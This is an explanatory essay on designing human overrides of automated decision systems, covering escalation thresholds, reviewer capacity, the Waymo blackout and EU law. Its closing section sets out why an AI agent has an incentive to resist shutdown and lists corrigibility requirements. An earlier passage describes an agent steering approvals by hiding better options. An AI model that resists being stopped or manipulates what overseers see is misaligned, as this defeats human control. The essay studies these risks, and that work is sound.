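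The third reason is that reviewers can discover kinds of error that nobody thought to test for. Suppose a faulty data feed causes the benefits office to refuse 50 valid claims a week, or 2,600 a year if nobody fixes it. The reviewers in the table's first row might notice the pattern, but if they check every case, they add 96 errors a week, or about 5,000 a year. If they check a random 5% of cases, they add about 250 errors a year and still see two or three of the faulty refusals each week.

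Someone has to compare overrides to find the faults behind them. The Allegheny staff corrected many individual cases but apparently did not realise that a single fault was causing the wrong scores. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides to detect reviewers' biases and improve the AI. That works only if reviewers record why they disagreed and someone with access to the system reads their reasons.

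## At which points can a human step in?

People can limit what a system may do before it makes any decisions, check its decisions one by one, or hear appeals afterwards. Checking individual decisions is the most familiar form of human control. The table lists seven options in the order they arise. Most organisations need several, because people can catch errors at one point that they miss at another.

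| Option | What a person does | Main cost | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Defines what the system may do | Blocks some good decisions | Any breach of a stated limit | Bad decisions within the limits |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each action beforehand | Staff time and delay in every case | Errors visible in the single case | Better options that the system never proposed |
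| Delay with a veto | May block an announced action before a deadline | Waiting | Errors that someone notices in time | Cases that nobody looks at |
| Escalation | Decides the cases that the system passes on | Staff time in some cases | Errors that the system can anticipate | Confident errors |
| Sampling | Checks some finished decisions | Staff time, after any harm has begun | Common faults | Rare faults and most individual errors |
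| Appeal | Reconsiders a decision when someone objects | A burden on the person affected | Harmful errors that people recognise | Errors in people's favour, and errors they don't contest |
| Disengagement | Takes the system out of control | Every case goes to the fallback | Faults that affect many cases | Isolated errors and past harm |

### Limits, approval and delay

A limit applies to every case without anyone watching. A benefits agency could, for example, bar its software from cutting any payment by more than 10%. The limit would also block some correct cuts, so caseworkers would have to handle those.

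Approval lets a person accept or reject each decision, but only from what the system proposes. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a study from Santander bank's AI lab, argues that an agent can obey every rule about actions and still steer the outcome by choosing which options to show. Suppose an agent offers a manager three suppliers and leaves out a better one. All three comply with company policy and the manager picks the best of them, so the approval step doesn't reveal the omission. The study proposes generating the options outside the agent and enforcing the limits there too.

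A system can delay an action and then go ahead unless someone vetoes it. This takes much less staff time than requiring approval for every action, because staff need to look only at cases where someone objects. The delay also lets the person affected correct the record. A family that learns its benefit will fall in 30 days can send in a missing payslip, which a reviewer reading the file could not have supplied. But the delay doesn't protect the family if the letter goes to an old address.

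### When should a system escalate?

Escalation reserves reviewers' time for the cases where they are most likely to be worth their cost. Let *p* be the probability that the system's decision is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *c* the cost of a review and *h* the reviewer's error rate on such cases. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it escalates, the organisation pays for the review and bears the loss from the reviewer's errors, a total of *c* + *hL*. Escalation is cheaper when *pL* > *c* + *hL*, which simplifies to:

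*p* > *h* + *c*/*L*

Suppose a wrong decision costs $5,000, a review costs $50 and reviewers err in 5% of cases. The system should escalate when its own risk of error is above 6%, which is the reviewers' 5% error rate plus 1% for the review ($50 divided by $5,000). Escalating has an expected cost of $300. At a 10% risk of error, acting alone has an expected cost of $500, so the system should escalate. At a 3% risk, acting alone costs $150, so the system should decide without a review.

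Most of this threshold comes from the reviewers' errors. Halving the cost of a review lowers the threshold only to 5.5%, while halving the reviewers' error rate lowers it to 3.5%. Higher stakes also have a limited effect. Even if a wrong decision cost $500,000, the threshold would be just above 5%, because it makes no sense to pass a case to someone more likely to get it wrong. Severe cases therefore need better reviewers, such as a specialist or a panel, as well as more escalation.

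The loss can also depend on the kind of mistake. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested escalation on software that predicts when the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They treated a missed warm day as being as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as being as bad as three. If the reviewer is always right, the software should escalate a "safe" prediction when its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a "warm" prediction only when it exceeds 33%.

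Some uncertain cases do not need a reviewer. For example, if an application leaves out the applicant's rent, the system can ask the applicant. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this clarification and distinguishes it from deferral because the agent keeps control of the decision.

### Overconfident systems

The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that the system is wrong in about 6% of the cases where it estimates a 6% chance of error. If it always understates its risk by four percentage points, it reports 5% when the true risk is 9% and acts, at an expected cost of $450 instead of $300. This raises its effective threshold from 6% to 10%. A system that overstates its risk by the same amount starts escalating at a true risk of 2% and wastes reviewers' time.

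In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. They also tested eight language models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, inferring each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. One model's escalation rate implied 97% confidence, although no model's average accuracy was above about 80%.

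A system that estimated its risk of error at 3% in every case would never reach the 6% threshold, so it would escalate nothing. If it were actually wrong 20% of the time, its errors would cost an average of $1,000 per decision, compared with $300 for sending the decision to a reviewer.

The models tested were weaker than today's best, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained one model to compare the expected costs step by step. When the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, this model made the right choice almost every time, even on a task left out of its training. Without that figure, it had to estimate *p* itself, which is harder than applying the rule, and it chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

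Estimates of *p* are least reliable on unfamiliar cases. When Yu and colleagues applied their software to ten other river sites, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but a rule based on its own confidence escalated only 8% to 36% of days. A separate check of how far each day's data lay from the training data flagged every day at all ten sites. Sending every day to reviewers is safe if the reviewers are good, but it leaves nothing automated until someone recalibrates the software for the new river.

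### From the reject option to learning to defer

The escalation rule extends an idea from early pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a machine should reject a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for a yes-or-no question. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers "no" if it is below *c*, and rejects the case in between. Here *c* is the cost of rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error. If *c* is 0.2, the machine answers only when it is more than 80% sure. The escalation rule reduces to this rule when *L* = 1 and *h* = 0.

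Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejected case, whoever receives it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which training also accounts for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who will decide. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard form of the resulting rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. In the notation above, *h* now varies from case to case and the penalty for a review is zero.

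A case should go to a human when the human is less likely to get it wrong, which is not always when the software is least certain. If software misreads a blurred scan 30% of the time and a radiologist misreads it 40% of the time, the software should handle it. If the software misreads another scan 10% of the time and the radiologist only 2%, that scan should go to the radiologist.

A reviewer's accuracy can also change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks an expert's recent results and defers less when accuracy drops. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer, though only with simulated experts. In the $5,000 example, a rise in the reviewers' error rate from 5% to 10% would raise the threshold to 11%. Because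 the reviewer was tired, the system would then keep cases it was more likely to get wrong, so giving the reviewer a break may be the better remedy.

Reviewers can also run out of time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a queue in which each escalated case delays later ones, so the best escalation threshold depends on the backlog. If an extra case imposes $100 of delay on the others, the total cost of a review is $150 and the threshold in the example rises from 6% to 8%.

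When reviewers can check only some of the doubtful cases, they may do more good by starting with the errors they can fix. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. They compared ranking the answers by risk alone with ranking them by risk, severity and ease of repair. Nearly all the answers selected by either method were wrong, but about 43 of those chosen by risk alone had a definite correction in the available evidence, compared with 102 under the broader ranking. The broader ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, so it would be a poor choice for medical advice.

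### After the decision

Escalation provides no evidence about the decisions the system makes on its own. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that becomes too confident about one type of case will stop escalating it and never receive the corrections that would show its mistake. Their algorithm guards against this by using a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy until it has enough reviews.

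People can also review a random sample of finished decisions. A sample of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one faulty decision if the fault affects one in 200, but only a 5% chance if it affects one in 10,000.

The people who check the sample need to be more accurate than ordinary reviewers. Suppose a system errs in 3% of the cases it keeps, and an auditor misjudges 5% of them. The auditor will disagree with the system in about 7.7% of cases, mostly because of the auditor's own mistakes. A second opinion on each disagreement, or a check against later outcomes where they exist, would give a better estimate of the system's error rate.

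An appeal can correct a decision that sampling missed, because the person affected has a reason to look for the error. Appeals cost the organisation little, partly because many people never make one. When an appeal succeeds, the organisation should therefore look for the same error in other cases and correct those too. It may also need to pay compensation, since paying a benefit late does not cover the interest on a loan a family took out while waiting.

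Disengaging the system is the remedy for a fault that affects many cases at once, but staff must then handle every case. If they normally receive 500 escalated cases out of 10,000 a week, disengagement gives them 20 times as many. An agency can reduce this load by postponing some decisions or disengaging the system for only one type of case, but it needs to plan this beforehand.

People must also be able to disengage a system without waiting for it to escalate. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models AI oversight in which a human can intervene only if the agent asks. It uses this restriction to study what would make an agent ask in settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. Where people can feasibly force an intervention, depending on the agent to ask would give up a safeguard for no good reason.

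### Speed and reversibility

A human can prevent harm only if there is time to notice the problem, decide and act. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified them, and predicted a collision only 1.5 seconds before impact. It first warned the driver, who had been looking down, with 0.2 seconds left, and the driver took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Emergency braking therefore needs a built-in rule that stops the car.

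A benefit cut can usually wait a month, so a delay during which a human can veto it works well. Appeals work for decisions that can be undone, such as wrongly suspending an account, but when the harm would be irreversible, such as an amputation or a death, any human check has to come before the action. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by having the system suspend an account instead of deleting it, or schedule a large payment for the next day.

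Canada's federal government applies this criterion to its own decisions. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets four impact levels, from decisions whose effects are often "reversible and brief" to those whose effects are "irreversible and perpetual". Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The directive's current assessment questionnaire still counts reversibility, and higher levels still require more human involvement.

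The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* combines reversibility with many other factors in one risk score. Questions about impact account for 52 of the 169 possible risk points, so a system with the maximum score for impact and no points elsewhere would get 31%, which puts it in the second-lowest level. Real systems will score some points elsewhere, but low scores for data and design can still offset a grave and permanent harm. Requiring a human decision whenever a serious harm would be irreversible, whatever the total score, would close this gap.

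### Who bears the cost of waiting?

A provisional decision affects people while a review is pending. Suppose an agency wants to stop a benefit of $900 a month and a review takes two months. If the agency stops paying at once and the cut is wrong, the family goes without $1,800 and may lose its home, which back pay will not restore. The agency would overpay $1,800 if it kept paying during the review and the cut was right.

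Let *p* be the probability that the cut is wrong, and suppose that wrongly losing a dollar harms the family *k* times as much as overpaying a dollar costs the agency. Continuing to pay does less expected harm than stopping when *pk* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 4, the agency should keep paying whenever the chance of error exceeds 20%. Appealed cuts are probably wrong more often than cuts in general, because people have more reason to appeal when they can see a mistake.

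The provisional decision also affects how long reviews take. An agency that keeps paying people while they wait has more reason to hire reviewers and finish quickly than one that saves money during the wait. For a prescription renewal, the best provisional decision may be to supply a few days' worth if the drug is risky to stop.

A one-way override gives the affected person more protection because reviewers can change a decision only in that person's favour. In the earlier example, an office's system gets 200 of 10,000 weekly decisions wrong. Suppose 100 of those errors are wrongful refusals, out of 2,000 refusals in total, and the other 100 are wrongful grants. If reviewers check every decision, correct half the errors and overturn 2% of the right decisions, the total rises to 296 errors. If they can only turn refusals into grants, they correct 50 wrongful refusals and wrongly grant 38 claims,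 so the total falls to 188.

One-way review reduces errors here because 5% of refusals are wrong, compared with about 1% of grants. It also prevents reviewers from taking a benefit away from someone entitled to it. However, it leaves all 100 of the system's wrongful payments in place and adds 38 new ones. One-way overrides are also a poor fit for decisions that affect people in opposite ways. In a child-protection case, for instance, allowing reviewers to change decisions only in the parents' favor could endanger the child.

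### Responsibility and explanation

Legal responsibility also depends on how a person takes part in a decision. Chiodo and colleagues classify designs using computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. They treat the human as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program can consult:

- In trivial monitoring, the human can stop the program but cannot otherwise affect its result.
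- In endpoint action, the program consults the human once, and the human's answer is the final output.
- In involved interaction, the program consults the human repeatedly and uses the answers as it goes.

Consulting a person counts as involved interaction only if their answers can change which outcomes remain possible. With a route planner, for example, a driver who can only accept or reject a single route is doing trivial monitoring. Choosing among several finished routes is endpoint action, and discussing the destination, timing and stops is involved interaction. By this definition, a reviewer who can block a benefit refusal but can't grant the claim is doing trivial monitoring.

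Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction, in which the program asks a human questions as it runs, makes a decision easier to explain because each question reveals something about what the program is doing at that point. This splits one large black box into several smaller ones. But it also makes it harder to tell which human answer or machine step was responsible for a harmful result. With a single approval at the end, it is clear who approved the decision, but the reasoning behind it may stay hidden. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

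The formal definitions distinguish the three designs, but the trade-off rests on an informal argument. Good records could make the trade-off less severe. If the program's steps are repeatable, investigators can rerun a case with one human answer changed and see whether the result changes. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because nobody knows how the person would have answered questions they were never asked.

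Responsibility that is easy to assign may also fall on the wrong person. Uber's test driver could brake or steer but could not change how the car classified pedestrians, so Chiodo and colleagues count the design as trivial monitoring. The driver still bore criminal and civil liability, despite allegations of flawed technology and a poor safety culture at Uber. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases when the cause of a harm is hard to trace. When workers had breathed asbestos at several firms and nobody could show which exposure caused their cancer, the courts divided liability among the employers in proportion to the exposure at each.

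## What keeps an override usable when it is needed?

An override can fail even when every control works. Uber's test driver had a brake and a steering wheel, but the car gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. Besides time, the person using an override needs information about the case, authority to disagree with the system, capacity to handle all the cases that arrive, a working fallback and the skill to take over. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collects examples in which at least one of these was missing in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

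### Time

Road vehicles have unusually exact rules about time. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. They may do so only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the car needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand", which works as follows:

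1. The car warns the driver, keeps driving and switches off any entertainment on its built-in screens.
2. After 4 seconds at most, it makes the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first warning.
4. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops in the safest place it can reach.

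The car may skip the 10-second wait if it has a severe fault. Otherwise, at 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres during the wait and needs at least another 160 metres to stop. If it keeps up that speed, it must therefore warn the driver more than half a kilometre before an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit. For an imminent collision, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve without relying on the driver.

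Ten seconds is well above the mean takeover times measured in cars, but those means don't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a research review, cites 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. Older drivers typically take longer, and times measured in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars. If only 1% of handovers took more than 10 seconds, a fleet with 10,000 handovers a day would have 100 late ones, so the car must be able to stop without the driver.

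A quick takeover can still be unsafe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that safety also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation. A driver can take the wheel within a second without knowing what triggered the takeover request.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver can respond. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. Few offices check their reviewers this closely, but a log of review times is a similar check. It can show, for example, that reviewers are approving files in 40 seconds that take ten minutes to read, which means they aren't reviewing them.

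### Information

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had told pilots little about MCAS and trained them inadequately, and the EDPS describes how they hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The pilots had controls that could counteract MCAS, but they first had to work out what was moving the nose.

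A reviewer who sees only a score and a recommendation has a similar problem. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores partly because they could look up the original records.

Giving reviewers the system's explanation helps less than one might expect. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An explanation of how a system usually reaches its decisions may not reveal that it can't handle the present case. Reviewers probably gain more from evidence that the system did not produce, such as the claimant's own letter, or from a warning that the case is unlike those in the training data. When reviewers' written reasons merely repeat the system's explanation, that is a sign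 that they lack good information.

### Authority

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, found that advisers had changed the category in fewer than 1% of cases.

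DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a low override rate can also mean the system is very good. To tell whether it is, an organisation needs a separate estimate of the error rate, for example from experts who decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. Suppose they find that 500 of an office's 10,000 weekly decisions (5%) are wrong, while reviewers override only 20. Even if all 20 overrides are right, they correct only 4% of the errors. In Poland, advisers could have corrected at most one case in 100, so their review was adequate only if the algorithm put about 99% of people in the right category, which is hard to believe of a system that reduced each person's prospects to one of three groups.

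Reviewers can be discouraged from overriding a system even when they have the authority to do so. DLA Piper notes that a reviewer may have to give more justification for disagreeing with the system than for agreeing. If an override takes a page of explanation and approval takes one click, a busy reviewer will need to be very sure before objecting. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove this incentive to approve, but reviews would take somewhat longer.

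### Capacity

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so Waymo's cars request advice from remote assistants when it is unclear how to proceed. The assistants don't steer the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That can be enough if the cars need help at different times.

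On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an assistant's confirmation that it is safe to cross and wait for the answer. Waymo's first account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

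According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above usual and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

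Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that the stops therefore don't measure the company's effect on the roads.

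The city's account is harsher. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis apparently counts stops rather than cars. Officials complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the mayor, Daniel Lurie, as saying he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. First responders could move a single car by hand, but the city evidently had no quicker way to stop the fleet than that call.

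A small shortfall in capacity can cause such delays. Suppose assistants can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request waits six minutes for an assistant. If arrivals then fall to 90 a minute, the queue shrinks by only ten a minute and takes another hour to clear. Waiting cars also block other cars, which may then need help too.

Phil Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that the industry had poor methods for sorting and assigning requests for help when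 they exceed capacity. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered, and a first-come, first-served queue does not account for that.

Waymo responded mostly by reducing the number of requests for remote assistance. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

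This fix seems reasonable, since most of the confirmations probably added little. Waymo had introduced them as a precaution early in its deployment and kept them as the fleet grew. But the fix removes a human check in conditions that are far from normal. Police directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.

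The fix also deals with only one cause of simultaneous requests. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that, the same month, several robotaxis caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service there again. A company can't write a rule for every storm or earthquake in advance, but it can decide how long the queue may get before it stops sending out cars.

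An office can also run out of reviewers. Suppose its system makes 10,000 decisions a week, a review takes 20 minutes, and five reviewers each spend 35 hours a week on reviews. Their combined 175 hours are enough to review 525 of the 10,000 decisions.

| Share of cases escalated | Cases a week | Hours needed | Full-time reviewers needed | Cases that five reviewers can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
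| 5% | 500 | 167 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 333 | 9.5 | 475 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 28.6 | 2,475 |

When 5% of cases go to human review, five reviewers are already busy 95% of the time, and if one of them is sick for a week, 80 cases are left over. A new form that the system can't read, or a change in the law, could raise the share to 30% and add about 2,475 unreviewed cases every week. After four weeks, 9,900 cases would be waiting, almost 19 weeks of work for the same staff.

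This queue might never form if managers insist that reviewers finish every case. Reviewers will then have three and a half minutes for each case instead of 20, and all 3,000 will still be recorded as reviewed by a person. The age of the oldest waiting case is therefore a useful warning sign only when read alongside the time spent on each review. Hiring 24 more reviewers for a surge that may never come is expensive. Cheaper precautions include training other staff to help, ranking cases by the harm that delay would do, and slowing the system's intake once the queue reaches a set length.

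### A working fallback

The fallback for Waymo's cars was to stop and wait, which is harmless when one car does it on a quiet street but not when many do it at busy junctions. Smith has argued for years that the standard for automated driving should set minimum requirements for a safe stop. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably be classed as level 3, the level that relies on a person to take over.

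A fallback should also keep working when the system loses power or communications. The blackout hit Waymo's facilities too, which is why the company had started returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm. Smith points out that the cars could not have received any advice if the outage had cut all wireless communications. The minimum risk manoeuvre in Regulation 157 is more robust because the car carries it out with its own sensors and brakes, without needing a network or a response from the driver.

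In an office, the equivalent mistake is a manual procedure that needs the same database as the automated one. Staff may have a paper form for emergency payments but be unable to look up who is entitled to a payment when the database is down. An organisation can look for such shared parts on a diagram, but it will find more by switching the system off for an afternoon. It is safest to assume a fallback doesn't work if nobody can remember when it last ran.

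### Retained skill

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* describes the difficulty of monitoring a machine and explains why operators lose the ability to take over from it. Skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may no longer be good at the task. Yet people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also noticed that the early supervisors of automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, which their successors would never do. She suggested regular periods of manual work, or simulator practice where that was impossible.

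In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

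Loss of skill is only one of the remaining explanations. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Critics noted that the workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and tired doctors may find less. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it. Since such tools usually raise detection, the patients or working conditions may also have changed.

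The result is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but weak evidence of how much skill they lose. Hospitals could learn more by switching the AI off for randomly chosen examinations over a year or two and comparing the results with those of doctors who don't use it. Where the AI helps, patients examined without it would get worse care, so simulated cases may be better.

The same applies to a benefits office. If each reviewer decides five of their 105 weekly cases before seeing the system's answer, they keep up some practice, and the office gets an up-to-date human baseline at little extra cost.

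### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them in a few cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. DLA Piper notes that European data protection authorities expect the human involved to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, a standard that a Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides would not have met.

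Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many used in employment, credit and the justice system. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the article requires that the person supervising such a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, read its results properly, reject or replace its decisions, and shut it down. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. Under draft European Commission guidelines, adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

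These duties do not yet apply. National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Bauer gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators will struggle to enforce Article 14 because they can observe procedures but not ability. They can check that a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but this is poor evidence that the reviewer would catch an error. Enforcement is also harder because Article 14 sets no minimum review time or staffing level, whereas Regulation 157 sets limits in seconds that an inspector can test on a track. This flexibility is understandable in a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but it leaves each organisation to produce its own evidence that an override works.

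### Testing an override

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026, describes what such evidence could look like. The EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment for EU institutions and does not present it as a test of legal compliance. Several items directly measure the conditions for a usable override.

The most informative test is probably the seeded error, in which testers regularly insert a wrong decision among the real ones and record whether the reviewer catches it and how quickly. The EDPS adds that this must not affect the people whose cases are under review, so testers need to remove each seeded case before anyone acts on it. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If they also found 60 real errors in the same period, there were probably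 about 75 in total, of which they missed about 15.

This estimate assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. An obvious mistake, such as a claimant born in 1850, makes reviewers look better than they are. Testers can make seeded errors more realistic by reusing errors that appeals have uncovered. They should also measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, because the override formula depends on that rate as well as the rate at which reviewers catch errors.

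Seeding two errors a week also gives reviewers a regular reason to look for mistakes. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who checks 105 a week would otherwise see an error only about every ten weeks and might stop expecting one.

The checklist also calls for recording and analyzing every override and measuring operators' average reaction time. Averages can hide problems, as they do with drivers, so an office would learn more from the share of reviews that took under a minute, broken down by reviewer and time of day. Other items set a maximum workload per shift and require that operators be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

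A drill can test whether an override really works. A manager might order the system to stop without warning and time how long it takes to find someone with the authority, halt the decisions and start the fallback. During the San Francisco blackout, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. A drill with several hundred simultaneous simulated requests might have revealed the problem beforehand.

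Drills and seeded errors take up staff time, which a minor decision may not justify. If an organisation can't spare that time for a consequential decision, it has no good grounds for counting the override as a safeguard. The results also go out of date. The EDPS wants organisations to reassess their oversight whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make the reviewers' training obsolete.

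## Will the AI system accept being overridden?

An override works only if the system gives way to it. An autopilot sometimes trims against a pilot who pushes on the controls, but it can't foresee or prevent the pilot pressing the disengage button. An AI agent that plans its own steps could do both. If someone may stop the agent before it finishes, its plan can include avoiding the stop.

An AI system can have an incentive to resist being stopped even if it has no survival instinct. If an agent earns a point for each benefit claim it closes and a supervisor halts it with 400 claims left, it loses the chance to earn 400 points. A plan that keeps the supervisor from halting it therefore scores higher. Most other goals create the same incentive, because an agent can't pursue them once it has stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's summary: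 "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Researchers usually discuss whether an AI system will accept being overridden in terms of what the system prefers. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preference only by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

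### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues described how an acceptable agent would behave in *Corrigibility* (2015). Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
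4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Thornley's shorter 2024 version, as Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem hard, because an agent that did nothing would meet the others.

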